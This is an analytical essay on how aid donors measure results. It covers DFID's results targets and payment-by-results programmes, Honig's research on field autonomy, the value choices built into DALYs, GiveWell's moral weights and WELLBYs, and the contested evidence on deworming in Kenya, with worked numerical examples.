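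ICAI concluded that the emphasis on aggregate results had favoured what DFID could measure and deliver within short programmes, which lasted three years on average. It suspected that staff increasingly achieved impact "in spite of the tools and processes" for managing results. ICAI based these judgements on its earlier reviews, interviews and three country studies, but did not compare DFID with how it worked before 2011, and contractors have their own reasons to dislike targets. Those earlier reviews gave DFID one of the top two grades for impact in 63 per cent of cases, a better record than for delivery.

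Results targets probably didn't decide which problems DFID worked on, either. The Treasury told it to spend £500 million a year on malaria, which fits the critics' argument. But DFID also had to spend 30 per cent of its budget in countries affected by conflict or instability, where results are hard to achieve and to check, and ministers later reserved £1.8 billion for economic development. The results agenda had more influence on how staff and contractors ran their programmes.

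DFID (2015) only partially accepted the recommendation to look beyond quantitative indicators, and ICAI (2018) still listed the department's management of results as an outstanding issue.

### Paying by results

DFID went further with payment by results, under which a government, charity or company receives money only after it has achieved something agreed in advance. By 2016 the department had 19 such programmes worth £2.2 billion, with about 30 per cent of the money tied to results. *Payment by results in international development* (Clist, 2018) reviewed the eight DFID-funded programmes that had usable evidence.

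| Programme | What earned the payment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gavi, the vaccine alliance | National vaccination rates | Rates rose, but not because of the payments, and countries over-reported |
| Health Results Innovation Trust Fund, many countries | Mostly the number of medical procedures | Mixed |
| Reproductive health, Pakistan | Quantity of services | On most indicators, no better or worse than comparison areas |
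| Health care, northern Uganda | Clinical performance scores | 50% of available points, against 20% in a conventionally funded region |
| Girls' Education Challenge | Test scores and attendance | More attention to learning, less willingness to take risks |
| Education, Ethiopia | Pupils sitting and passing exams | Gains not attributable to the payments |
| Education, Rwanda | Pupils sitting exams, teachers' English | No consistent effect on the number completing school |
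| Employment Fund, Nepal | Trainees still in work after 3 and 6 months | Non-farm employment up 15 to 16 percentage points |

The two best results should be interpreted with caution. DFID did not choose the Ugandan region at random, and the Nepalese study compared the whole training scheme with no scheme, so the method of payment may have contributed little.

Gavi's experience is close to what Campbell's law predicts. It based payments on vaccination figures that governments reported themselves, and those figures became less reliable once money depended on them. Household surveys that didn't affect payments showed that Gavi was overpaying for countries' progress. In Ethiopia, the exam agency in effect marked on a curve, so the pass rate should have stayed the same however much pupils learned. The agency then changed its statistical method, the pass rate rose, and DFID paid for the increase.

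There was less evidence of neglected work than Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would suggest. In Zimbabwe, health workers who earned payments for some services treated just as many patients with the services that earned nothing. But the payments did little for the rewarded services either, so they drew little effort away from other work. Clist found no clear case of providers choosing the easiest people to help. However, contractors told ICAI that they had sometimes done this to hit their targets, and they had little reason to invent it.

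Payment by results mostly failed to give recipients the freedom to find their own solutions that its supporters had expected, because DFID kept its usual procedures and added the payment terms on top. Charities in the girls' education programme avoided risks even though only about 10 per cent of their money was at stake. Clist recommends either small payments for simple things that are cheap to check, or long contracts that offer large payments for an excellent measure of something the donor cares about and give recipients real freedom over how to achieve it. He found no example of the second kind, and thinks projects between the two did worse than ordinary aid.

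His sample leaves out programmes that had no evaluation, including a malaria programme in Tanzania that ended after suspicions of fraud, so the overall record may be worse.

### Navigation by judgment

The political scientist Dan Honig tried to compare agencies under tight control with agencies under loose control, which neither Natsios nor ICAI could do. *When Reporting Undermines Performance* (Honig, 2018) uses ratings for more than 9,000 projects that nine aid agencies ran in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. His book, *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), extends the data to more than 14,000 projects and adds over 130 interviews. The title is his phrase for letting field staff decide how to proceed, instead of having headquarters steer them by rules and targets.

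Honig accepts that control limits fraud and favouritism and keeps staff from acting on mistaken hunches. He thinks a fixed recipe works best when a task resembles baking a cake. But managers at headquarters can't know everything that staff on the ground pick up. He imagines a youth training project whose ally in government, a minister, is about to lose his job. A good local officer would hear the rumours and begin working with career civil servants. An officer tied to a plan might not be allowed to, and might eventually stop listening for rumours. Honig expects these limits on local staff to matter more where conditions change quickly.

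Honig measured unpredictability with an existing index of each state's fragility in each year. Autonomy was harder to measure, so he combined five measures into a score from 0 to 1. They came from surveys of how donors behaved after the 2005 Paris Declaration, an agreement between donors and recipients on making aid more effective. The measures covered whether an agency used the recipient government's own financial and purchasing systems, whether it set up separate project offices, how predictable its aid was, and whether it made recipients buy from the donor's country. He took these as signs of how far headquarters would give up control and how secure the agency was with its political masters. The scores agreed fairly well with a small survey of aid experts (correlation 0.73).

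Honig put all the project ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. The agencies judge success by a broadly shared OECD standard, which covers such things as effectiveness and sustainability, but they may apply it differently, so a 4 from one agency may not mean the same as a 4 from another. Honig therefore compared each agency's projects only with one another. Leaving out other adjustments, his model is

rating = agency's own baseline + (a + b × autonomy) × fragility

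He found that ratings fell as countries became more fragile (*a* was negative), but fell less for agencies with more autonomy (*b* was positive). For the least autonomous agency in the data, the predicted rating was more than half a point lower in a country as fragile as Nigeria than in one as stable as Armenia, against an average rating of 4.3. The pattern held when he compared projects in the same sector, or in the same country over time.

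Because each agency has its own baseline, the model can't show which agency did better in Armenia or anywhere else. It only shows that the disadvantage of tight control grows, or its advantage shrinks, as countries become less predictable. The type of work matters too. *Navigation by judgment* (2018), a University of Oxford notice for a talk by Honig, says that judgement is particularly valuable where an aid programme's goals are hard to measure accurately, which is far from the case when handing out HIV drugs in a stable country.

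The ratings come from the agencies or from evaluators they use, so they could be biased. If an agency is always generous to itself, that doesn't distort the result, because the generosity is already part of its baseline. But an agency that faces little scrutiny might be especially generous about projects in places that outsiders can't easily visit, and that would look like a benefit of autonomy. Honig compared some ratings with original project documents and found that they broadly matched. With only nine agencies, one or two unusual ones could also have a large effect on the result.

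His data are less useful for studying USAID and DFID. The nine agencies include DFID but not USAID, and each has a single autonomy score for the whole period, which rules out comparing DFID before and after it adopted the results agenda. None of the five measures directly counts targets or reports.

Honig accepts that trusting staff will lead to more mistakes. In Devex's *Q&A* he said that aid agencies needed to get over their "glass jaw", their fear of what stories about fraud would do to their reputation. That is easier for an agency that isn't at risk of being abolished by its government. Honig expects the least secure agencies to tighten control the most, whether or not it helps their projects, because they need numbers to show their critics. USAID tightened control under Atwood in the 1990s, when the State Department and a hostile Senate chairman were both trying to end its independence.

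## What is lost when interventions are ranked in disability-adjusted life years?

DFID's results framework listed newborn lives saved, people reached with clean water and people with better land rights in separate rows, with no way to compare their value. The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) solves part of this problem by putting deaths and illnesses on one scale. Funders can then rank programmes by their cost per DALY averted.

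### The sum and its weights

The calculation has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

- years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death
- years lived with disability = cases × disability weight × duration in years

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) gives the example of a condition that makes someone deaf for ten years and then kills them five years early. With a weight of 0.333 for deafness, the loss is 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs.

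The World Bank sponsored the study that introduced the DALY, working with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Harvard School of Public Health, and used the unit in its 1993 *World Development Report*. *Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) sets out the value choices behind the unit: how many years of life to count as lost when someone dies, how much weight to give a year at different ages, how to compare illness with death, and how much weight to give a future year relative to a present one.

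Researchers have twice changed how they obtain the disability weights, according to Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*. In 1993 a panel of public health experts assigned weights to six classes of disability, defined by how far they limited daily life. For the 1996 revision of the Global Burden of Disease study, a small group of health professionals set the weights by making "person trade-offs". Suppose one of them judged a year of life for 1,000 healthy people to be worth as much as a year for 2,500 blind people. A year lived with blindness would then be worth 1,000 ÷ 2,500 = 0.4 of a healthy year, so blindness would have a weight of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

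This exercise drew heavy criticism, and the 2010 round of the study replaced it with a survey in which people read or heard descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. Interviewers questioned members of the public in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and others answered through an open web survey. The more evenly opinion divides, the closer the two conditions are in severity.

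The new question had an odd effect on blindness. Many people answered that the blind are perfectly healthy and just can't see, as *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture “Vision for the World”* recounts. The weight fell from about 0.6 to 0.195, and WHO later revised it to 0.338. For an invented operation that costs $100 and gives someone ten years of sight, the price changes as follows:

| Weight for blindness | DALYs averted | Cost per DALY |
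|---|---|---|
| 0.600 (1994) | 6.0 | $17 |
| 0.195 (2010 round) | 1.95 | $51 |
| 0.338 (WHO's revision) | 3.38 | $30 |

Cataract surgery does a patient the same good whichever disability weight is used, but *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health* reports that the apparent global importance of cataracts fell substantially with the 2010 weight.

The weight for complete hearing loss varied even more. It was 0.033 in the 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, 0.215 in the 2013 round, and 0.669 in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*. In *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015) concluded that the weights are sensitive to details in how a survey describes a condition.

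### Future years and young lives

The original DALY also contained two adjustments unrelated to severity. Age weighting made a year lived at 25 count for about 1.5 and a year lived at 5 for about 0.7. Murray justified this by arguing that children and old people depend on adults. Discounting reduced the value of future years by 3 per cent a year, so a healthy year gained ten years from now counted 26 per cent less than one gained today.

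The 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study dropped age weights and discounting from its DALY calculations. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the purpose was to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret, but there were also ethical objections to both. Age weights value the lives of children and the elderly below those of young adults, and discounting reduces the credit for prevention, whose benefits come late.

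Analysts who calculate cost-effectiveness, as opposed to the size of the disease burden, still often discount. This can decide which programme wins. Suppose $800 averts a death that costs 80 years of life, and $100 cures a condition of weight 0.2 that would have lasted 40 years. Without discounting, the prices are

800 ÷ 80 = $10 and 100 ÷ (0.2 × 40) = $12.50

per DALY, and averting the death is the better buy. With continuous discounting at 3 per cent, a year that lies *t* years ahead counts for e^(−0.03*t*), and a stretch of *T* years adds up to (1 − e^(−0.03*T*)) ÷ 0.03. Eighty years shrink to about 30.3, and forty shrink to about 23.3. The prices become

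800 ÷ 30.3 ≈ $26.40 and 100 ÷ (0.2 × 23.3) ≈ $21.50

and the cure is now the better buy. Discounting hits the death harder because more of its lost years lie far in the future. The two programmes tie at a rate of about 1.3 per cent. National guidelines generally recommend between 1.5 and 5 per cent for health benefits, so an analyst who used any rate in that range would choose the cure.

Other choices can also reverse the ranking. The Global Burden of Disease study measures years lost against the longest life expectancy recorded anywhere, while economists studying a single country often use that country's own. If local life expectancy gives 60 more years, averting the death costs $13.33 per DALY and the cure ranks higher even without discounting. The cure also ranks higher if the condition's disability weight is 0.3 instead of 0.2.

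Setting the discount rate for health to zero doesn't settle the matter, because analysts still discount money. If a programme costs $100 and averts 10 DALYs, waiting ten years cuts its cost in today's money to about $74 at a 3 per cent discount rate, while the DALYs keep their full value. Waiting another ten years looks better still, so a funder following this reasoning would never spend anything. Some economists think this puzzle has little practical importance. In 2021 WHO recommended that analysts report results both with health benefits discounted at 3 per cent and with them undiscounted.

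The two programmes in the example are easy to reorder because they are close in price. *Environmental Burden of Disease in Europe* compared nine risk factors in six countries, and its overall ranking stayed more or less stable with or without discounting and age weights.

### What the unit leaves out

Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years*, found the implications of age-weighting and discounting unacceptable. The 2010 reforms removed both adjustments, but their other objections still apply. They argued that measuring the burden of disease and allocating a budget require different information, and that spending money to minimise total DALYs is inequitable. For example, a measure of disease burden can leave out who is poor, but a health minister deciding what to fund might care whether patients could pay for treatment themselves.

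Disability raises a harder question of fairness. Suppose a hospital can save only one of two patients, each with 40 years left to live, and one of them uses a wheelchair because of a condition weighted 0.3. Saving the other patient averts 40 DALYs. Saving the wheelchair user averts

40 − (0.3 × 40) = 28

because the sum treats part of each of her remaining years as already lost. Most people would be appalled by a doctor who chose on this basis.

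Lowering a condition's disability weight narrows the gap between the two patients, but it also reduces the credit for treating the condition, as happened with blindness. Asking disabled people to set the weights may lower them too, since people who become paraplegic adapt more than outsiders expect, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman noted. A funder can avoid this tradeoff by using disability weights to value cures and ignoring them when deciding whose life to save. This is inconsistent, but it is probably closer to what most people believe. Economists have also proposed giving extra value to health gains for the severely ill, and reporting who gains and loses alongside the total.

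Since 2010 the disability weights have deliberately measured only health, so they omit much of how illness affects a person's life. A woman left incontinent by a childbirth injury may lose her marriage and friends, and surgery may restore more than her health. The weights are also the same in every country, although blindness may be a heavier burden in a poor country than in a rich one. However, uniform weights and life tables are meant to treat people equally. If analysts used local life expectancies, a death at a given age would count for less in a poor country than in a rich one.

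Reforms to courts and civil services have no DALY estimate. An analyst might estimate how many killings a better police force prevents, but not how a shopkeeper's ability to recover a debt affects anyone's health. Such reforms are therefore missing from cost-per-DALY league tables, rather than ranked low in them, and a reader who looks only at the table has no reason to think of them.

### Ord's argument from the spread

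Ord responds to worries about DALYs by arguing that the differences between programmes are far larger than the errors in the unit. Training a guide dog and its owner in the United States costs about $40,000. Surgery for trachoma, an infection that causes blindness, costs less than $20 per patient cured in Africa. The same money could therefore cure more than 2,000 people, a difference too large for any plausible disagreement over disability weights to change the choice.

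He then takes 108 interventions from *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (2006), which range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. The same money would avert about 15,000 times as many DALYs if spent on the best intervention instead of the worst, and about 60 times as many as if spent on the median one. He says reasonable disagreements about weights, discounting and age might change a figure "by as much as a factor of two". Even if the best interventions were ten times worse than they look and the worst ten times better, the gap would still be 150-fold.

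The factor of two is too low for some conditions, such as deafness, for which Ord's own weight was about ten times the figure from the 2010 round. The compendium's estimates also contain errors, including a serious one for deworming, and errors tend to make a list's best entries look better than they are. But Ord's tenfold allowance at each end covers much of this, and his main point stands that a health ministry that pays for whatever it paid for last year may be wasting most of its money.

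But this argument is strongest for funders who choose badly now. A careful donor has already ruled out the programmes at the bottom of the list and is comparing those near the top, where prices may differ by only a factor of two or three, so the choice of weights matters again. Ord also wants funders to consider every intervention that analysts have studied, but this would still leave out those nobody has studied.

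Smallpox eradication wasn't among the 108 interventions in the compendium, but it was more cost-effective than any of them. It cost about $1.5 billion in 2013 dollars and has saved more than 100 million lives, at less than $15 each. The example was chosen from campaigns that worked, so the figure is weak evidence of what the next eradication attempt would return, but it does show that the best opportunity can be missing from the table.

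### GiveWell's moral weights

GiveWell compares programmes that save lives with programmes that raise incomes, which DALYs alone can't do, so it assigns its own values, called moral weights, to each kind of benefit. GiveWell (2025) sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1, and averting a year of full disability at 2.3. It values averting a death at 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

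GiveWell's values for preventing deaths differ from a plain DALY count. If GiveWell valued each year lost to death at 2.3, as it does a year lost to disability, preventing the death of a newborn who would have lived another 80 years would be worth 184. GiveWell assigns it less than half that, and places a higher value on preventing a five-year-old's death, even though the five-year-old has fewer years to lose.

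The values have also moved a long way:

| Basis | Averting a child's death | Averting an adult's death |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members' own values, early 2019 | 48 | 85 |
| After a survey in Ghana and Kenya | 100 | 100 |
| After a further survey of about 70 large donors in 2020 | 134 at age five | 86 at age forty |

The research organisation IDinsight surveyed 1,820 low-income people in Ghana and Kenya. Its article *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that respondents put a higher value on averting deaths than earlier estimates had implied, and consistently preferred saving children under five to saving older people. These findings pushed GiveWell towards health charities and away from programmes that raise incomes.

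About 38 per cent of respondents chose averting children's deaths over any amount of money the survey offered, up to $10 million, according to GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)*. They may have misunderstood the question, or they may sincerely believe that nobody should put a price on a child's life, in which case there is no exchange rate for a survey to find. IDinsight tried better explanations, time to think and rewards in pilots in Kenya and India in 2025. None of these made the answers more consistent, and many respondents gave moral principles as the reason for their answers.

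GiveWell calls its current approach to valuing consumption unsatisfactory and "based on a number of ad hoc projects". It calculates that if it doubled the value it places on consumption, a life-saving programme now rated at 10 times the value of giving cash would rise to 12, because children who survive in better health also earn more later. A programme that raises incomes would rise from 6 to 12, and GiveWell would fund more programmes of that kind. It directed $397 million to health and development programmes in 2024, so a value it admits is uncertain affects many people.

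### Measuring wellbeing instead

The Happier Lives Institute, a British charity, wants to replace all these values with one measure. A wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, for one year. The institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) used it to recalculate GiveWell's values for consumption and child deaths. The British Treasury now includes WELLBYs in its guidance. In principle the unit can cover anything that makes people more satisfied with their lives, including relief from stigma, a higher income or an honest local court.

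The main dispute has been over StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression in Africa with talking therapy. In 2023, GiveWell estimated that it produced 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, compared with 70 for insecticide-treated nets. The Happier Lives Institute now estimates that StrongMinds produces one WELLBY for every $25, or 40 per $1,000. Trials of therapy usually measure symptoms of depression, so analysts must convert the scores into life satisfaction and guess how long the benefit lasts. The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, lists the conversion among GiveWell's concerns.

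Comparing therapy with nets requires a further assumption about how good the saved lives will be. Suppose a net saves a child who will live 60 more years and rate her life at 5 out of 10. If a life rated 0 is no better than being dead, the net produces 60 × 5 = 300 WELLBYs. If the break-even point is 2, it produces 180, and if it is 4, only 60. Life satisfaction surveys can't settle where that point lies, because they only cover the living. The Happier Lives Institute has acknowledged that nets could beat therapy under some assumptions, and at one stage recommended the Against Malaria Foundation as well as StrongMinds.

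Few charity evaluators use the WELLBY so far. Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026) found 24 estimates for charities, by four evaluators whose methods differ somewhat. The institute claims in its *2025 Annual Review* (2026) that the best programmes have hundreds or even thousands of times the impact per dollar of typical ones. Given the small number of estimates and the differences in method, some of that spread must be error.

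### Does a common unit cause the bias?

For choices among the outcomes it counts, a common unit mostly makes value judgements visible. A funder who refuses to use one still has to split the budget. An official who gives half to clinics and half to eye surgery has placed a value on sight, but nobody can see or dispute that value. The DALY's value judgements were published, and critics got age weighting removed. Anyone who disagrees with GiveWell's figure of 134 can change it in the charity's published tool and see which grants would be rated differently.

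Since 2010, the disability weights have been based on asking people who is healthier. The answers were similar in very different countries, which surprised people who had expected culture to matter more. Critics reply that the answers agreed because the question had become so narrow. If the critics are right, researchers gained consistency by leaving out much of the harm blindness does. The researchers claimed only to measure health, but a funder who treats the new weight as the full value of sight will show measurability bias, underfunding cataract surgery because its other benefits are harder to measure.

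The benefits that DALYs leave out are more likely to change a ranking when programmes avert similar numbers of DALYs per dollar. A programme that averts half as many DALYs per dollar as the best one needs unmeasured benefits equal to its measured ones to match it, and reduced stigma or avoided income loss might well amount to that. A programme that averts one-sixtieth as many needs unmeasured benefits 59 times as large as its measured ones, and it is hard to believe they are that large. A funder can run this check on any health programme in a DALY ranking.

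A cost per DALY can't be calculated for a court reform because its benefit hasn't been measured. The bias comes from requiring a cost per DALY before considering a programme, and a funder can drop that requirement and still use DALYs. Agencies can also ignore DALYs altogether. DFID's staff seldom trusted their own value-for-money figures enough to use them to choose between programmes, so league tables can't explain much of what DFID neglected. The tables are more likely to have influenced donors who follow GiveWell, whose recommendations rest on such comparisons.

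## How well did the measured evidence on deworming hold up?

Deworming is among the cheapest things an aid donor can fund, and few aid programmes have had their effects measured for so long. Researchers have still argued for two decades about what the measurements mean, even though reliable knowledge is the least a donor should get from preferring measurable programmes.

### The school trial

Intestinal worms infect about a quarter of the world's people. *Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) evaluated a deworming programme that a Dutch charity ran with the health ministry in Busia, a poor farming district in western Kenya. The programme covered 75 primary schools with over 30,000 pupils. The researchers sorted the schools by area and by whether they had other charity projects, listed them alphabetically, and put every third school in the same group. Group 1 got free treatment from 1998, Group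 2 from 1999 and Group 3 from 2001, so the schools still waiting served as the comparison. This assignment wasn't random, but a school's name is unlikely to affect its pupils' health.

Nurses gave pupils a pill against the common worms every six months, and a second drug once a year in schools where schistosomiasis was widespread. Girls of 13 and over were not supposed to get the pills, because of fears about birth defects. In 1998, 78 per cent of eligible pupils took at least one dose. The schools also had lectures on hygiene, but a year later their pupils were no cleaner and no more likely to wear shoes than pupils in the other schools, so the programme's effects probably came mostly from the drugs.

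By early 1999, 27 per cent of pupils in Group 1 had a moderate or heavy infection, compared with 52 per cent in Group 2, which was still waiting for treatment. Absence from school fell by about a quarter. If 30 pupils in 100 would otherwise have been away on a given day, that means 7 or 8 more in class.

Earlier trials had found much less, and a review published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 declined to recommend mass treatment. Miguel and Kremer thought the trials had found small effects partly because of their design. Worms spread through soil and water, so treating one child protects others. Suppose 70 per cent of pupils would attend without any pills, and treating half the pupils in each school raises attendance to 78 per cent among them and 75 per cent among their classmates. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of 3 points, although the pills raised treated pupils'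 attendance by 8. In one Jamaican trial, heavy whipworm infections fell by 95 per cent among treated pupils and by 43 per cent among those on a placebo. Some of the fall in the placebo group may have happened anyway, because the trial had picked children with unusually heavy infections.

Miguel and Kremer assigned whole schools to deworming, so their estimate included the benefit to classmates. They also used the number of treated pupils near each school to estimate the benefit to neighbouring schools. With these gains included, an extra year of school attendance cost only $3.50.

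The trial found no improvement in test scores. This is only weak evidence against the programme, because the expected gain was too small for the trial to detect. A year of schooling raises marks by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, so an extra 7.5 per cent of a year should raise them by at most about 0.03. Miguel and Kremer made the same point about their own results.

### Coding errors and choices of method

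Miguel and Kremer had been sharing their data with other researchers since 2007. A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine re-analysed it in two papers with the same main title, *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*. In the first, Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015) repeated the original calculations and corrected the mistakes. In the second, Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) chose their own methods.

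| Finding | Miguel and Kremer | Errors corrected | New methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer infections in treated schools | Yes | Largely unchanged | Not a main outcome |
| Better attendance in treated schools | Yes | Largely unchanged | Depends on the method |
| Better attendance in neighbouring schools | Yes | Little evidence | Not a main outcome |
| Better exam results | No | No | No |

The most important coding error affected the estimated spillovers between schools. The original code was meant to count pupils at all schools within 6 kilometres, but it stopped after the nearest twelve. With every school included, the estimated spillover between more distant schools became small and very imprecise.

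Whether this undermines the attendance result depends on what one adds up. As an invented illustration, suppose the gain inside treated schools is 6 points with a standard error of 1.5 (a measure of how far chance alone might move the estimate). That is four standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. Now add the gain from distant schools, estimated at 0 with a standard error of 3. If the two errors are independent, the total is still 6 points, but its standard error is

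√(1.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.4

and a total less than two standard errors from zero doesn't pass the usual test of statistical significance. Hicks, Kremer and Miguel (2015), in *Deworming externalities and schooling impacts in Kenya*, argued for leaving out the distant schools, where the data could show little either way. That is a reasonable choice, but they made it after seeing the corrected numbers.

The second paper's result depended on a different choice, whether to analyse the two years of data separately or together. Davey and colleagues treated the study as a stepped-wedge trial, in which groups start treatment at different times until all have it. Taking each year separately, they found weak evidence or none that attendance had improved. When they combined both years, the odds that a pupil would be in school were 1.82 times as high with treatment. At that ratio, if attendance were 70% without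 treatment, it would be about 81% with it.

Analysing the years separately discards information, which makes a real effect easier to miss. But combining them brings in the change in Group 2 schools, which were waiting for treatment in 1998 and received it in 1999. Worm infections in the area vary with the rains, so a model has to separate the effect of the pills from the effect of the year. Davey and colleagues found some evidence of better attendance, with a high risk of bias. In Medical Xpress (2015), Davey urged caution about claiming educational benefits from this study alone.

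*The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas*, the reply from Miguel and Kremer's side, argued that all three main findings had survived: fewer infections, better attendance and no gain in test scores. It added that many scholars had received the data and updated tables, that students had apparently used them for replication exercises, and that nobody had made contact to discuss the differences. This shows that Miguel and Kremer weren't hiding the corrections, but an error in one of the best-known trials in economics still stayed in the published article for more than a decade while donors cited it.

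### Treating everyone

Most of the other trials tested whether mass treatment makes children heavier, taller or less anaemic. Many were too small to detect a modest gain, so reviewers pooled their results. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, and the Campbell Collaboration, which does the same for social policy, found no average benefit for nutrition or schooling. Another analysis, which used more results from the same set of studies, found significant gains, most notably in weight.

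The two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest. *A positive consequence of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of school health programmes, sets the later estimates side by side:

| Analysis | Average weight gain | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2019 | 0.11 kg | −0.01 to 0.24 |
| Rival analysis | 0.13 kg | 0.03 to 0.24 |

The estimates differ by 20 grams, and both analyses are consistent with a gain of about 0.1 kg. Only the other analysis reports a significant effect, because its interval just excludes zero and Cochrane's just includes it. A donor who reads only whether each result was significant would think the evidence conflicts.

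Both sides also agree that trials which treated only children known to be infected found large benefits. Mass treatment also gives pills to uninfected children, which lowers the average benefit. If infected children gain 0.4 kg and 30 per cent of children are infected, the average gain is 0.12 kg.

Testing children and treating only the infected ones costs more than treating everyone. Miguel and Kremer cite a cost of as little as 49 cents a year to treat a child in a mass programme. If 30 of every 100 children are infected, treating all 100 costs $49, or $1.63 for each infected child. If a test cost $2, testing all 100 and treating the 30 would cost about $215, or over $7 for each infected child. *Meta-analysis and public policy* (Croke, Hamory and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument for treating everyone, and reaffirms that mass treatment improves health and is cost-effective. Kremer and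 Miguel co-wrote it, so it is partly a defence of their own position. Their case still depends on how much 0.1 kg matters to a child, which a meta-analysis of weight can't settle.

The pooled evidence on attendance is less favourable. *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, a Campbell review, cites an average gain of 1 per cent, with an interval from −1 to 3, and concludes that the case for deworming on the basis of school attendance is unproven. It also reports problems with how the trials measured attendance. The Kenyan gain of 7 or 8 points may be larger partly because worm infection around Busia was high by international standards. A ministry elsewhere that expected the same gain would probably be disappointed, even if the Kenyan estimate is right.

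### Earnings twenty years later

Deworming's reputation among donors now depends mainly on what happened to the Kenyan pupils as adults. Group 3 started treatment in 2001, so Group 1 had three more years of it and Group 2 had two more. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) compared the groups two decades after the programme began, with an effective tracking rate of 84 per cent. Those with the extra years spent 14 per cent more on consumption, earned 13 per cent more an hour and were 9 per cent more likely to live in a town. Because the pills cost so little, Hamory and colleagues estimate the return to society at 37 per cent a year, which they call conservative.

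Following children for twenty years and finding most of them is a remarkable achievement, and few programmes of any sort have such evidence. The size of the gains is hard to explain, though. Pritchett and Sandefur's surveys put the extra pay from a year of education at about 8 per cent on average. If pupils gained 7.5 per cent of a school year in each of two and a half years, schooling would raise their pay by

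2.5 × 0.075 × 8% = 1.5%

The other 11 or 12 points would have to come from something else, such as better health, a move to town that led to better work, or luck in which schools ended up in which group.

The pattern across pupils also doesn't look like a simple chain from fewer worms to more schooling to higher pay. Miguel and Kremer found the largest gains in attendance among the youngest children, while Hamory and colleagues found most of the economic effects among men and among those who had been older at the time of the program. Possible reasons are that the nurses gave few pills to girls over 13, and that the older pupils had been working for longer by the time of the survey.

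The estimate has also changed. *The Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming in Kenya* (Kremer, 2020), a January 2020 draft, reported gains of 10 per cent in consumption and 7 per cent in total earnings. The 7 per cent need not conflict with the 13 per cent gain in hourly earnings, since the two measures differ, but the consumption figure rose from 10 to 14 per cent by July. A change of that size between drafts is a reminder that producing an estimate from survey data involves many decisions.

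There is little other evidence on adults. Research on a hookworm campaign in the American South around 1910 found that school attendance rose more in places with heavier infection, but that campaign wasn't a trial. Croke and Atun (2019), in *The long run impact of early childhood deworming on numeracy and literacy*, followed up a Ugandan trial seven to twelve years later and measured reading and arithmetic, not earnings. The experimental evidence that deworming raises adult incomes therefore comes largely from one set of 75 schools.

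### A price that was wrong by a factor of about 100

While economists argued about school attendance, many donors judged deworming by its place in a cost-effectiveness ranking. The 2006 edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, which Ord later used, put the cost of treating common intestinal worms at $3.41 per DALY averted. In 2011 GiveWell obtained the calculation behind this figure and found several errors. Correcting them raised the estimate to about $326.

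On Ord's scale of DALYs averted per $1,000, the published figure comes to

1,000 ÷ 3.41 ≈ 293

and the corrected one to about 3. An intervention that had seemed close to the top of his list belonged below the median of 5. The compendium had been in print for five years before GiveWell checked the arithmetic.

The corrected figure covers only health, not any increase in what the pupils might earn later. GiveWell kept recommending deworming charities because of that possible increase.

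### Paying for a long shot

For years GiveWell's model counted only 13 per cent of the measured gain in income, because such a large effect seemed implausible given how little the pills did for children's health. In Karnofsky's formula for combining an estimate with a prior, a discount that large requires an error variance about 6.7 times the prior variance, if the prior is centred on no effect. If the measured gain had a standard error of 6 percentage points, the prior would have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. A donor with that prior would have been surprised by any gain in adult income above about 5 per cent.

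One can also read the discount as odds: roughly a 1 in 8 chance that the gain is as large as Hamory and colleagues measured, and otherwise nothing. A funder who believes this thinks the programme probably has little effect. Here is why it might pay anyway, with an invented income of $1,000 a year:

- measured gain: 13% × $1,000 = $130 a year
- after the discount: $130 × 0.13 ≈ $17 a year
- in a district with a tenth of Busia's worm burden: about $1.70 a year

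Two and a half years of pills at 49 cents a year cost about $1.23. If the average gain of $1.70 a year starts ten years later and lasts for 40 years, it is worth about $18 today at a 5 per cent annual discount rate, or more than 14 times the cost. People are unlikely to notice a gain that small, and most districts might gain nothing.

A bet like this differs from the growth research in Halstead and Hillebrandt's example because people can use evidence to argue about the 1 in 8 probability. Another large follow-up could raise or lower it a good deal. GiveWell helped to pay for *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (2021), which makes sense given how heavily GiveWell's grants depended on the answer.

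The calculation assumes that the income gain stays constant throughout a person's working life. In 2022 the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that the gains seemed to shrink from one follow-up survey to the next. If the $1.70 gain in the example falls by 10 per cent a year, its present value drops from about $18 to about $7. That is still more than five times the cost of the pills, but a charity that had looked twice as good as the alternatives might now look worse than them. GiveWell accepted that it should have considered decay, though it expected a smaller correction than the institute did.

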